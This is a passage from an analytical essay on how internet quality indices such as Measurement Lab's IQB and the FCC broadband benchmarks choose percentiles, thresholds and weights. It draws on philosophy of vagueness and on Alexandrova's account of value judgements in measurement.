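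More than 30% of countries had nearly perfect scores at the 75th percentile, and scores were more spread out at the 50th. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8, so the broad pattern held, but some countries changed rank. Those changes matter little for a world map but are important if a fund pays the twenty lowest-scoring countries. The paper recommends comparing several percentiles but doesn't settle which is best.

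Scores differed more sharply between activities. At the 75th percentile, perfect scores were common for web browsing but rare for gaming, where nearly half of countries scored below 0.5. With one dataset and the published weights, a gaming score below 0.5 means that a country failed at least two of the four requirements. An average over the six activities can hide these failures, because perfect scores for browsing and streaming offset a low score for gaming.

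These results show that the choice of percentile matters, but they do not test the choices with the most striking effects. The paper aimed to test whether rankings stay stable when the reference values change, but its reported results vary only the percentile. They keep the same thresholds, weights and averaging rule, so a correlation of 0.8 between two percentiles is not evidence that rankings would stay stable if those changed. The paper recommends further work on uncertainty, on differences between cities and the countryside, and on giving the activities unequal weights.

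Earlier work cited in the paper suggests that weights matter. Gerpott and Ahmadi (2015) examined the ICT Development Index, in which the International Telecommunication Union combined 11 indicators of access, use and skills. They argued that its weights favoured use and skills too heavily, and they built an alternative that included broadband speed and call reliability. Different weights produced substantially different country rankings.

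### Is one number worth having?

The OECD handbook sets out ten steps for building an index, from developing a theoretical framework, through choosing the data, weights and aggregation rule, to testing and presenting the result. It recommends varying uncertain choices to see how the rankings change, preferably several at once, since two choices may matter only in combination. In the IQB, for example, the latency percentile determines whether a region passes, and the weights determine whether failing would lower its score. Varying one while keeping the other fixed could therefore suggest that neither affects the result.

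The handbook also suggests breaking the index down into its components to find out what drives a good or bad score. It describes an index as useful for starting a discussion but able to hide serious failings in some areas.

Ravallion is more sceptical in *Mashup Indices of Development* (2012). He calls an index a "mashup" if its builders have little theory or established practice to guide them and so are free to set many "moving parts". He complains that the meaning of such indices is often unclear, that users rarely learn what trade-offs they contain, and that rankings may depend on arbitrary weights. He doubts that these indices, even with better warnings, add much to a dashboard that shows the components separately.

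The IQB has many adjustable parts, but it is not a pure mashup, because the way networks and applications work limits how those parts can be set. Research on users' ratings could also replace some of the experts' judgements with measured effects. There is much less guidance for the top tier, since no experiment on video calls can determine how many points a good call should earn relative to a good gaming session.

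A single score suits M-Lab's aim, which was to produce a number that policymakers would quote instead of download speed. They are unlikely to quote a dashboard of 24 results. A speed ranking also makes extreme trade-offs, because it gives latency and packet loss no weight. M-Lab's chart of the components also addresses part of Ravallion's complaint for anyone who looks at it.

But people will often repeat the score without the chart. A minister who hears that a region scores 0.74 learns only that it meets the cut-off. A grid of six activities and four requirements would show her that the region's latency is too high for every activity, and that money for faster downloads would be wasted there.

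## Where to draw the line between good enough and not

Every pass or fail in the IQB depends on a threshold that somebody chose. Because "good" is vague, measurements alone cannot justify that choice.

### One more millisecond

A delay of 30 ms is fine for a video call, and no caller would notice if it rose to 31 ms. It seems safe to assume that one extra millisecond never turns a good connection into a bad one. But the assumption leads to an absurd conclusion:

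1. A connection with a delay of 30 ms is good for video calls.
2. If a connection with a delay of n ms is good for video calls, so is one with a delay of n + 1 ms.
3. Therefore a connection with a delay of 2,000 ms is good for video calls.

Applying the second statement 1,970 times leads from the first to the third, and applying it more times would imply that no connection is bad. We can also run the argument in reverse, starting from a two-second delay, which is clearly bad, and removing a millisecond at a time to "prove" that 30 ms is bad too. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because the ancient version removes grains from a heap one by one.

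The second statement seems to be the faulty one, but the main theories of vagueness disagree about what is wrong with it. In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson defended epistemicism, the view that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know. On this view, there is a longest delay that still counts as good, perhaps 187 ms. A regulator who sets the limit at 150 ms has almost certainly not picked the true boundary, and she could not tell if she had.

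Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, think a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings and no hidden boundary. For video calls, we could reasonably draw the line at 120, 150 or 200 ms. A delay of 30 ms is good and a delay of 2,000 ms is bad wherever we draw it. A delay of 160 ms is good if the line is at 200 ms but bad if it is at 150 ms, so on this view it is neither true nor false that 160 ms is good. Supervaluationists also say it is false that one more millisecond never turns a good delay into a bad one, because every acceptable line has a last good millisecond, though not the same one.

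Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees. "A delay of 160 ms is good" might be 0.6 true, and the same claim about a delay one millisecond longer is slightly less true. After nearly two thousand such steps, the claim is false. Contextualists think the boundary moves with the situation, so the same delay can be good enough for a chat with a friend but too long for a music lesson.

None of these theories offers a way to find the right threshold by timing more connections, but they all allow us to choose one and give reasons for it. For example, a country may set its voting age at 18 even though people don't all develop good judgement at the same age. It needs a rule that officials can apply to everybody in the same way, and 18 is defensible where 5 or 40 would not be.

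A threshold for delay, such as 150 ms, can be justified in the same way, without showing that 150 ms is better than 151. It should put the clear cases on the right side, and there should be good reasons for placing it roughly where it is, such as how bad mistakes in each direction would be. If a missed problem is much worse than a false alarm, as people often assume when they set danger thresholds for AI models, it makes sense to draw the line on the cautious side of the unclear cases.

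### The American definition of broadband

"Broadband" started as a vague word for a fast connection, and the US government has attached numbers to it. In 2015, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a benchmark of 25 Mb/s for downloads and 3 Mb/s for uploads, usually written 25/3. It raised the benchmark to 100/20 in 2024. The 1.5-gigabyte film from earlier takes eight minutes to download at 25 Mb/s and two minutes at 100 Mb/s. The change in upload speed may matter more, because if a video call sends 3 Mb/s, a 25/3 line can carry one call and a 100/20 line can carry six.

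Sukow reports in *Commission Splits Over “Reasonable and Timely” Portion of Section 706 Report* that the new 100/20 benchmark matched the speeds other federal agencies already used in their funding programmes. This is a good reason to choose 100/20 over, say, 90/15, even though it has nothing to do with how well either connection works. If two agencies draw different lines, a town can have broadband according to one but not the other.

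The largest of these programmes is the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, known as BEAD. The law behind it calls a home or business "unserved" if it cannot get reliable service of at least 25/3, and "underserved" if it can get that but not 100/20. The service must also have a short enough delay for real-time applications, which the programme set at 100 ms. Assuming the delay is acceptable, the categories work like this:

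| Best service available (Mb/s) | Category |
|---|---|
| 24/3 | unserved |
| 25/3 | underserved |
| 99/20 | underserved |
| 100/20 | served |
| 1,000/15 | underserved |

The last row shows that a very fast download does not make up for a slow upload here, although it could in the IQB's weighted average.

A household that can get 99/20 may therefore qualify for a subsidised connection while its neighbour with 100/20 does not, though neither could notice the difference. Any other threshold would create the same apparent unfairness between some pair of neighbours. The law reduces the damage by using two thresholds and requiring states to put unserved places first. Suppose a state can afford to connect 1,000 homes, and has 1,000 with 10 Mb/s downloads and 9,000 with 90 Mb/s. The priority rule would connect all 1,000 of the slowest homes, while picking at random from all homes below 100 Mb/s would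 connect only about 100 of them.

### The same line with a different verdict

The FCC also uses its benchmark in a yearly review under Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act. Congress asks it whether modern broadband "is being deployed to all Americans in a reasonable and timely fashion". In 2024 the commissioners voted 3–2 that it was not. The commission opened another inquiry with its *Nineteenth Section 706 Report Notice of Inquiry* (2025), and on 14 August 2026 it found that deployment was reasonable and timely.

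The 100/20 line did not move between the two verdicts, but coverage improved. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* gives the share of people who could get 100/20 without a satellite as 94.5% in June 2023 and 96.9% in June 2025. The share without such service therefore fell from 5.5% to 3.1%, which is the same improvement that the FCC's press release (2026) describes as a fall of about 43% over two years in the number of people without it.

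But the law sets no percentage that counts as "reasonable and timely", so better coverage alone did not determine the new answer. If the test is whether providers are making good progress, the 43% fall is strong evidence that they pass. The law can also be read as requiring that everybody be reached in reasonable time, and the remaining 3.1%, or roughly ten million people, is a good reason to conclude that this hasn't happened. The FCC presents its 2026 finding as a return to the plain language of the law, but even with "broadband" defined exactly, "is being deployed to all Americans" supports both readings.

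The result also depends on which services are counted. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said that rural deployment is approaching universal availability once satellite is included. According to the press release, 77% of Americans can choose among at least three fixed services at 100/20 Mbps, but only 43.4% can if satellite is excluded.

In *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, Gomez (2026) called it misleading to say that 99.7% of the population has access to satellite broadband at 100/20. She pointed out that fewer than half of satellite users actually experienced those speeds in 2025, and that typical uploads range from 10 to 30 Mb/s, so the 20 Mb/s upload threshold falls in the middle of that range. Trees and buildings can block the signal, and service slows where many people share it. Broadband Breakfast similarly reports an Ookla finding that Starlink subscribers reach 100/20 speeds 44.7%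 of the time.

Her objection would apply at any threshold. Requiring an advertised speed of 100/20 is a different standard from requiring a measured speed of 100/20. Advertised speeds are easier to check for every address, including those where nobody subscribes yet, but measured speeds are closer to what a subscriber would call having broadband.

### Arguments for a higher or lower line

In 2024 the FCC also adopted a long-term goal of 1,000/500, which it abolished in August 2026 without replacing it. According to the news report *FCC abolishes gigabit speed goal, suggesting it is unfair to slower technologies*, the commission thought a gigabit goal was not "technologically neutral", because fibre networks routinely reach such speeds and other kinds often can't.

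Gomez answered that neutrality means judging every technology by the same standard and supporting the ones that do best. In her view, lowering the standard so that a particular technology can pass is the opposite of neutral. A uniform standard can indeed be neutral even if some technologies fail it, but this doesn't show that the standard should be 1,000/500. Any standard favours the technologies that can meet it, and 100/20 already rules out most old copper telephone lines. Anyone choosing a number has to explain what people need the speed for.

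Supporters of a higher line mostly argue from future needs. Telecompetitor's *Rural commenters urge FCC to adopt higher broadband benchmark* reports that NTCA, an association of rural broadband providers, cited studies showing that demand is quickly outgrowing 100/20. NTCA worried that an easy target would leave rural areas unable to use telehealth, remote work and precision agriculture. This concern is serious when public money pays for construction, because a buried cable may have to last for decades, while the 25/3 benchmark lasted nine years.

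Another argument for raising the line is that providers already exceed it. NRECA, which represents rural electric cooperatives, noted that most of its members that sell broadband offer 100 Mb/s in both directions, and for many of them this is the slowest plan. Gomez added that more than 85% of the winners in an earlier federal subsidy auction had committed to gigabit service. These facts show that a higher line is achievable in some rural areas, but they are weaker evidence that people there need it. Some of the groups making the argument would also benefit from subsidies for faster networks.

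Gomez also cited a Nokia report, which claimed that new AI applications will need delays below 30 ms and more upload capacity. Nokia sells network equipment, so it has an interest in that forecast. Still, delay matters, and the benchmark leaves it out because it covers only download and upload speed. Raising the benchmark to 1,000/500 wouldn't address the delay for a satellite customer in Alaska whose connection takes more than 100 ms to respond.

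The best argument for a lower line is that it identifies the worst-off first, which matters when money is short. A high threshold puts people who can barely load a web page in the same category as people who wait a little longer for a large file. A lower line could also be cheaper to meet, leaving more money to help people who live where service is available but can't afford it.

Some of this disagreement goes away if the lines serve different purposes. A low line can show who needs help most urgently, and a higher one can set the standard for what gets built. *Section 706 Reply Comments* (2025), from Public Knowledge and other consumer groups, proposes something similar, with a higher benchmark for judging the present and separate aspirational goals. Keeping a distant goal does little harm if nobody loses money for missing it, but it also achieves little unless it affects what agencies fund.

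The choice of threshold matters more when more connections fall between the candidate thresholds. *Quality of Coverage (QoC)*, the study of mobile networks, tried several on the same data. Lowering the required speed from 35/3 to 5/1 raised its measure of how persistently a location stays usable by a median of roughly 500%. Raising the required speed to 100/20 reduced all the measures. Tightening the limit on delay from 150 ms to 100 or 50 ms had a more moderate effect. Officials who report coverage at one speed threshold should therefore also report it at the neighbouring ones, particularly for mobile service.

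### Seventeen experts and the IQB's thresholds

Measurement Lab took the IQB's thresholds from a survey, with no law or budget to base them on. It warns that they reflect the opinions of only 17 experts, who did not fully agree on any answer, and it treats the values as a first version.

Each published entry appears to be the most common answer, since one is a tie and another is simply "other". That method is fragile with so few people. Suppose five experts say gaming needs a delay of at most 100 ms, four say 50, four say 30 and four say 20. The most common answer is 100 ms, but if one of the five switches to 50, the threshold falls by half. The median would be 50 ms both times, so it would be a safer choice. Publishing all 17 answers would also show readers how much the experts disagreed.

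Some of the values are hard to explain by what the activity itself needs. Uncompressed music at CD quality takes about 1.4 Mb/s, so the 50 Mb/s that the IQB requires for high-quality audio streaming could carry 35 such streams at once. The experts may have assumed that other people in the household were using the line too. That would be reasonable, but the threshold would then depend partly on household size, which the question should have specified.

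The conflicting latency limits for gaming are not the only mismatch between the main table of Measurement Lab's report and its appendix, which is supposed to give the same information in detail. The two differ in these places (speeds in Mb/s, with the minimum-quality value before the high-quality one):

| Requirement | Main table | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming, download | 10 and 100 | 25 and 100 |
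| Gaming, upload | 10 and "other" | 25 and 100 |
| Gaming, latency | 100 ms and 50 ms | 10 ms and 1 ms |
| Gaming, packet loss | 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% and 0.1% |
| Video conferencing, download | 10 and 100 | 25 and 100 |
| Audio streaming, upload | 10 and 50 | 5 and 10 |
| Video streaming, latency | 100 ms and 50 ms | 100 ms and 20 ms |

All four gaming entries in the main table are identical to those for web browsing, most likely because somebody copied the wrong row.

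Results from the first test of the index support this. *Internet Quality Barometer (IQB)* describes gaming as the activity with the strictest requirements, and far fewer countries had a perfect score for gaming than for web browsing. With identical thresholds and a single dataset, every country that passed all four requirements for browsing would also have passed them for gaming, so the test must have used other values.

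It probably didn't use the 1 ms limit either. The United States had a perfect score at the 75th percentile, and it is hard to believe that even a quarter of American tests had a round trip of 1 ms or less. The paper mentions comparing results with the "minimum quality thresholds", so the appendix's minimum of 10 ms seems the best guess. If so, a perfect score in the test means a country met the minimum standard for every activity, a weaker achievement than the high-quality experience in Measurement Lab's worked example.

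### What a limit of 1 ms would require

Physics makes the appendix's high-quality limit for gaming almost impossible to meet. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a message can reach a server and return within 1 ms only if the server is within 100 km. A limit of 10 ms allows a server up to 1,000 km away, and a limit of 50 ms allows one up to 5,000 km away.

These distances assume a straight cable and equipment that adds no delay. Real cables follow roads and coastlines, routers need time to forward each message, and a home's Wi-Fi can use up the whole millisecond before the message leaves the house. Even under these assumptions, a circle with a radius of 100 km covers only about 31,400 square kilometres, so a country the size of Spain (about 506,000 square kilometres) would need at least 17 server sites. A 1 ms threshold would mostly show how close people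 live to a test server.

Game companies accept much longer delays. *Quality of Outcome (QoO)* (Monclair, Olden and Kunze, 2026), which proposes a different kind of score, lists limits that developers have published for their own applications. The limits for cloud gaming, in which a distant computer runs the game and streams the picture to the player, are a round trip of 80 ms and a download speed above 15 Mb/s. The limit for musicians playing together over the internet is a one-way delay below 20 ms. The 80 ms limit lies between the two in the IQB's main table and is 80 times the strictest one in its appendix.

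This doesn't make 80 ms the correct threshold for gaming. Monclair and colleagues note that requirements vary between games and that developers of similar applications may arrive at different figures. A chess player can wait half a second for a move, but a much shorter delay may make someone lose a shooting game, so any single limit for "gaming" will suit some players better than others.

### Scores that rise gradually

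Monclair and colleagues' Quality of Outcome framework uses two thresholds for each application instead of a single pass mark. At the optimal threshold, a better network would not noticeably improve the application. At the unacceptable threshold, the application may still run, but the experience is too poor. A network gets 100% at the optimal threshold, 0% at the unacceptable one, and a score proportional to its position in between.

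The full framework uses a minimum throughput, several latency percentiles and limits on packet loss. With latency alone, the calculation is:

score = (unacceptable − measured) ÷ (unacceptable − optimal)

Suppose an application works optimally with a delay of 50 ms and becomes unacceptable at 150 ms. A connection with a delay of 80 ms scores (150 − 80) ÷ (150 − 50) = 70%. With a delay of 56 ms, it would score 94%.

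Each extra millisecond between the two thresholds lowers the score by one point, which is a sensible answer to the sorites paradox. One millisecond never turns a good connection into a bad one, but it makes the connection slightly worse, and a hundred of them make it unacceptable. The score also shows differences that a pass mark hides. An engineer who cuts a delay from 140 to 105 ms gets no credit under a single limit of 100 ms, but in the graded example she raises the score from 10% to 45%.

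But somebody still has to choose the two thresholds, and the choice has a large effect on the score. The same 80 ms connection scores 50% if the unacceptable delay is set at 110 ms instead of 150, and 85% if it is set at 250 ms. Monclair and colleagues accept that there is no universally strict point at which network conditions become unacceptable. So both thresholds are hard to set for the same reason that a single line was hard to draw.

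Their solution is for application developers to set the thresholds, based on tests with a range of users, devices and network conditions. This would be a better basis than a small survey of experts, because developers can observe when people start to struggle. Under the framework, if a network meets the optimal threshold, people can assume that it is not to blame for a poor experience. A developer with a badly written application could, however, set a very demanding threshold to shift the blame to the network. Publishing the user tests along with the thresholds would make this harder.

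The straight line between the thresholds is another choice. In the invented video-call ratings from earlier, the average was 4.3 at 50 ms, 4.2 at 150 ms and 2.0 at 600 ms. If 50 ms is optimal and 600 ms unacceptable, the linear score at 150 ms is 82%. But the average rating at 150 ms has fallen by only 0.1 points out of a total drop of 2.3, which would correspond to a score of 96%. A curve fitted to real ratings would be more accurate for video calls, but a straight line is easier to explain and requires much less data. The framework explicitly trades some precision for simplicity.

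The IQB could use grading without a new survey, since it already has a minimum and a high-quality threshold for every requirement, but those thresholds would need fixing first. A gaming latency of 80 ms would score 40% with the thresholds in the main table and 0% with those in the appendix. For online backup, both latency thresholds are 100 ms, so the formula would divide by zero.

Quality of Outcome is unfinished, and its definitions may change in later versions. The January 2026 version is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its planned status is "informational", so it would not become a standard even after publication. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and this one was due to expire on 3 August 2026.

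Grading also cannot remove the need for a cut-off when a decision has only two outcomes. A fund that subsidises connections scoring below 70%, the IQB's cut-off, would in the example reject a home with a delay of 80 ms and accept one with 81 ms. The fund could instead pay more as the score falls, so that the second home receives only slightly more than the first. But if a home needs a new cable, a subsidy that covers only a small part of the cost may not help at all.

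## How value judgements enter a definition

A fund that helps one home and turns away its neighbour has to decide which kind of mistake would be worse, and measuring their internet connections more carefully won't settle that. People make similar value judgements earlier, when they define "quality". Every later finding about quality depends on those judgements, even if it looks like a plain fact about networks.

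### Is "quality" a thick concept?

Following Bernard Williams, philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. Calling somebody courageous describes how they act when facing danger and also praises them. "Good" and "right" are thin because they evaluate something but barely describe it.

On its own, "quality" is close to thin. A high-quality cheese and a high-quality violin have little in common except that both are good. "Internet quality" describes more, since a connection that drops every call can't have much of it. It also evaluates, because it would be strange to say that one line has higher quality than another but is no better, though a line can easily be faster without being better. So "internet quality" seems to be thick, while "download speed" isn't. Alexandrova and Fabian put "quality of care" in the same group as well-being and biodiversity, terms that nobody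 can define without some standard of what is valuable.

Measurement Lab needs "internet quality" to be an evaluative term. If the term meant only whatever the IQB formula returns, it would involve no value judgement, but a minister would then have no reason to want a high score. Measurement Lab's description of the top tier lists activities that users "should be able to perform online", and "should" is a value word.

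### Alexandrova's argument about mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. (A prudential judgement is about what is good for a person.) One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". If "internet quality" is thick, "villages have lower internet quality than cities" is also mixed, but "villages have slower downloads than cities" is not.

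Her argument for keeping such claims in science runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists test some claims with ordinary evidence even though a value judgement defines one of the terms.
2. That judgement limits what the evidence can show.
3. Rewriting the claims to remove the judgement only moves it, because somebody still has to choose the definition.
4. People who study a subject learn something about what is valuable in it, so taking the choice away from them wastes knowledge.
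5. Science should therefore keep mixed claims and adopt rules against their dangers.

For the second premise, Alexandrova points out that a researcher who measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are could never find someone who complains constantly but is doing well. Similarly, the IQB has no requirement about outages, so no amount of data could make its score show that outages alone had made a region's internet poor.

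The fourth premise is more controversial. Alexandrova gives the example of developmental psychologists, who came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what growing up in an institution does to orphans. Similarly, an engineer who has seen many video calls fail on fast connections has good reason to include latency in a definition of quality, which a philosopher without that experience might not think to do.

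She also describes two dangers. Imposition happens when researchers build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reasons to reject. Inattention happens when researchers don't notice that they are making a value judgement. Her example of inattention is a UK Treasury economist who told a civil servant that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" A regulator who assumed that broadband quality is just download speed would make the same mistake.

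### How this differs from inductive risk

Values can also affect how much evidence is enough. Richard Rudner explored this in the 1950s, and Heather Douglas revived it more recently under the name of inductive risk. If a few reports suggest that a drug causes heart attacks, a regulator might act on this fairly weak evidence because wrongly ignoring a heart attack risk is much worse than wrongly withdrawing a drug. Her values change how much evidence she requires, but not the definition of "heart attack".

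An official who has 40 speed tests from a region faces the same kind of decision when he asks whether they are enough to declare its internet poor. Unlimited accurate data would remove that decision, but he would still have to decide whether gaming is part of internet quality, which is why Alexandrova treats mixed claims separately.

The IQB uses 0.7 as the cut-off for both evidence and quality. For a single requirement such as latency, Measurement Lab explains a score of 0.7 as "sufficient evidence" in the datasets that a region meets the requirement. Someone very worried about overlooking bad connections could raise that to 0.9 without changing the latency a good connection needs. For an activity, and for the whole index, 0.7 means that enough of the requirements or activities passed, so raising it would change what counts as high quality. There is no obvious reason to use the same number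 for both.

### Nagel's distinction and the conditional proposal

Ernest Nagel argued in *The Structure of Science* (1961) that social scientists can avoid making value judgements of their own. He distinguished judging how far something meets a given standard, which he called characterising, from endorsing the standard, which he called appraising. To use one of his examples, a doctor can report that a patient's blood meets the definition of anaemia without saying whether anaemia is bad. An analyst could likewise report that a region meets 20 of the IQB's 24 conditions without saying that its internet is good.

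A natural way to apply this is to restate mixed claims as conditionals, such as "if quality means the equally weighted average of these six activities, then region A is better than region B". Someone who thinks gaming is a waste of time can accept that sentence. Holroyd gives a practical reason to write this way in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, a student journal article. If an economist measures class by asking people which class they belong to, and finds that it predicts saving, a colleague who defines class by occupation may misuse the result. Stating the definition in the conclusion makes this less likely and encourages others to test alternative definitions.

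Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose what goes after the "if". She considers three ways a follower of Nagel could keep scientists' values out of that choice. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends all three.

Scientists could adopt the definition used by the community they study. Alexandrova objects that people within one community disagree, and that any rule for resolving the disagreement is itself a value judgement. Peters answers that scientists could take the majority's definition, or report what share of people hold each one. Reporting the shares avoids relying on the scientists' own view. Following the majority is harder to call neutral, because it leaves a minority's needs out of the definition.

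Researchers could also study every definition. Alexandrova thinks there are far too many, since some traditions understand well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state. Peters points out that a researcher may pick a definition because nobody has studied it yet, which is a good scientific reason. But a ministry can't use that reason to choose the definition by which it funds regions.

The remaining option is a division of labour, in which philosophers or elected politicians choose the definition and scientists do the measuring. Alexandrova objects that value judgements come up throughout the research, and that this arrangement would waste what scientists know. Peters has a good answer to the second objection, which is that whoever chooses the definition would be doing the job badly if they ignored relevant knowledge from scientists. The first objection is harder to answer because,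 as the choices behind the IQB show, someone would have to go back to the politicians about activities, thresholds, percentiles and weights. Asking philosophers may not be much quicker. *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* (2022) reports the worry that a science of well-being would never start if it had to wait for philosophers to agree on a theory.

Holroyd also discusses an objection from Ludwig (2016) that the definitions contain terms that need defining. For example, Measurement Lab got the IQB's thresholds by asking experts what a "high quality experience" requires, so its definition of quality relies on the word "quality". Writing the numbers into the conditional stops the regress, because "a latency of at most 50 ms" contains no value word. The number still comes from the experts' view of a good experience, but a reader who sees only "50 ms" can't tell that.

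### Do mixed claims raise a special problem?

Peters also doubts that mixed claims are a distinct problem. Defining a concept could count as a step before science begins, in which case the science itself may still be free of values. He doesn't insist on drawing the line there, but argues that where we draw it depends on what we want to call science, which is partly a value judgement too.

He then argues that the values in a definition play the familiar role of setting the research agenda. A psychologist who defines well-being as life satisfaction has in effect chosen to study life satisfaction rather than, say, happiness. If she makes that definition clear in her conclusion, readers will notice the choice and she won't be imposing it on anyone. Even a small group of scientists who only ever used an obscure definition might produce perfectly objective results about it, although people could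 object on moral grounds to how they spent their time.

This seems right as long as the result is reported with its definition. Choosing to study gaming latency only directs attention to it, but calling the result "internet quality" also implies that a higher number is better for people. Much therefore depends on whether other people keep the "if" when they use the result, and Peters himself says that scientists and science communicators often fail to make their definitions explicit.

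### A ranking that decides who gets money

Funding is a hard test for the conditional proposal. Before BEAD money can go to the places with the greatest need, as *Analyzing Disparity and Temporal Progression of Internet Quality through Crowdsourced Measurements* (2023) points out, somebody needs a method for measuring internet access and quality at each location. Imagine a ministry that can afford to rebuild the network in only one of two regions and wants to choose the one with the lower score:

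| Region | Gaming | Each other activity | Score if gaming counts equally | Score if gaming doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| South | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An analyst can truthfully report both that North is worse off if gaming counts equally and that South is worse off if gaming doesn't count. But the ministry can't build in both places. If it builds in North, it is acting on the definition that counts gaming equally, whether or not anyone in the ministry has endorsed that definition.

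Nagel could accept this and say that the choice belongs to the ministry. The conditional form would even help the minister choose. If the other five activities share the remaining weight equally, North scores lower whenever gaming gets more than about 12% of the total weight. The minister can then ask whether gaming deserves more or less than that, which is a much clearer question than what "quality" means.

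Whether to count gaming is only one of the choices. If the analyst also allows for three percentiles, two sets of thresholds and two rules for combining the results, there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 conditional rankings. A minister is unlikely to read them all, and a newspaper will probably report, without the conditions, that North has the worst internet in the country. Conditionals are a good way to report such findings, but somebody with the authority to spend the money still has to pick one ranking. Congress did this for BEAD by writing speeds into the law.

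### What the IQB takes for granted

Alexandrova proposes three rules for mixed claims. Researchers should make the value judgements in their measures explicit, check whether the result depends on any disputed ones, and, if it does, consult the people concerned.

*We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* counts a choice in a measure as value-laden only if the evidence leaves it open and it has morally significant consequences. Publishing the IQB on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 would harm nobody, so that choice fails the second condition. Whether NDT reads too low on long paths affects funding, but laboratory tests can settle the question, so it fails the first. At least three choices in the IQB meet both conditions.

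Value judgements enter through the list of activities. Video streaming, audio streaming and gaming are mostly entertainment, and with equal weights they make up half of the score. Video conferencing covers both an appointment with a doctor and a chat with a friend, though a failed call may be much worse during the appointment.

The equal weighting is another value judgement. Measurement Lab introduces it in a worked example with the words "Let's assume" and gives no reason for it. Equal weights imply that a region which can't support gaming is as badly off as one which can't support web browsing. Many people would disagree, because they use a web browser to apply for jobs and deal with public offices.

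The choice of percentile is the least visible of the three. Measurement Lab describes the 95th percentile in statistical terms, as the upper bound of a typical experience without the extreme outliers. But the choice also determines whose connection represents the country, and at the 95th percentile, improvements to the slower half of its lines may not count. Someone who thinks the worst-off matter most would want a low percentile, while the median would suit someone who wants to know about ordinary life.

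Measurement Lab is quite open about its method, since anyone can look up its formula and weights. Alexandrova also asks researchers to acknowledge the alternatives and say that the disagreement is partly about values. A sentence explaining that the 95th percentile describes well-served users, and that other people may care more about the rest of the users, would largely meet this request.

### When the disagreement doesn't matter

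Some results hold whichever side is right, and Alexandrova says such claims get their objectivity "on the cheap". If region A scores higher than region B for all six activities, A has the higher overall score under any set of weights, so people who disagree about how much gaming should count can still agree that A is ahead. If A scores higher for all six at the 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, the choice of percentile doesn't affect the ranking either. Measurement Lab could publish the comparisons that hold under all these choices.

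Many countries' ranks would probably change under different weights, given how far gaming and browsing scores differed in the first test of the index. A country that scored 0.4 for gaming and 1 for everything else would get 0.90 with equal weights and 1 without gaming. That difference of 0.1 could easily change its rank, because so many countries score near the top.

### Who had a say

When a result depends on disputed values, Alexandrova wants four groups to discuss the choice: scholars with different views of the concept, the researchers who do the measuring, the officials who will use the results, and a representative sample of the people the resulting policies will affect.

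Measurement Lab consulted more than 60 experts between November 2023 and March 2025. It interviewed people at institutions including Meta, MIT and Brazil's national research network, and 50 experts attended half-day workshops in Madrid, Barcelona and Washington. It chose these cities to reduce travel costs and let more local experts take part. The published list of participants includes many network researchers and people from technology companies, along with several people who work on digital inclusion or for Giga, a United Nations project to connect schools. Two of the listed institutions are Brazilian, and none appears to be African.

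So the researchers were well represented, and the officials and advocates were to some extent. Ordinary users had at most an indirect say, because the six activities came from work on American broadband customers. Yet the IQB scores every country, and many of the lowest scores are in regions that hardly took part.

Measurement Lab wanted a more globally inclusive view of internet quality but admits that it "ultimately struggled" to get one. It suggests hiring someone outside the United States and the European Union and finding partner institutions there. Its proposed advisory committee would be open to anyone and required to recruit from under-represented places and fields. This would help, but volunteers with time to review proposals about network metrics are not a representative sample of the public.

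### Should gaming count for less in poorer regions?

*Internet Quality Barometer (IQB)* suggests giving gaming less weight where basic connectivity is the main concern, and there is a good case for this. A government that is trying to get web pages to load in its villages has more urgent problems than delay in online games, and a score that emphasizes gaming could distort its plans.

Dropping gaming from the definition affects the order of a country's regions only if some can support gaming better than others. If every region scores 0 for gaming, dropping it raises all their scores but leaves their order the same.

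The choice of weights can decide whether a region passes a fixed cut-off. A region with 0.3 for gaming and 0.72 for everything else scores 0.65 with equal weights, 0.68 if gaming counts half as much as the others, and 0.72 if it doesn't count. Without gaming, the region passes the 0.7 mark for high quality, although its internet hasn't changed. If an international fund only helps regions below 0.7, the region would lose its grant because somebody decided that gaming shouldn't count.

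The decision to give gaming less weight may also be based on a wrong assumption about what residents want. Young people in poor countries play games too, and some might make a living from it. Few people ask for something their connection has never allowed, so low demand for gaming is weak evidence that they wouldn't want it. Gaming also has the strictest requirements in the index, so giving it less weight reduces the reward for cutting delays, even though shorter delays would help people on video calls.

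Who makes the change matters. If residents say they would rather have the money spent on reliable browsing, a lower weight for gaming respects their wishes. If an office in another country assumes that preference on their behalf, it is imposing values in Alexandrova's sense. A national government can do this too. Under Measurement Lab's plan, policymakers who submit a custom version have to explain the change and its expected effect, but they don't have to consult residents.

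### Four ways to settle the choices

Leaving the choices to experts is quick, and it works best where the right answer depends on how applications behave. *Net Neutrality and Quality of Service* (2011) asks whether consumer associations have the expertise to understand how a proposed minimum value would affect perceived quality, and recommends involving universities and research institutes. That concern is fair for packet loss limits, but an expert on packet loss has no special knowledge of how much one person's gaming should count against another's backups.

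A survey of users can reach many more people than a workshop, including those who would never attend one. It suits questions about activities better than questions about thresholds, because people understand activities. The questions need careful wording. If the survey asks how often people do something, it will give a low weight to gaming and to video appointments with a doctor, which most people need rarely but may need badly. Somebody also has to decide how to combine conflicting answers. An average would give a small group of keen gamers very little influence, and whether that is fair is another value judgement.

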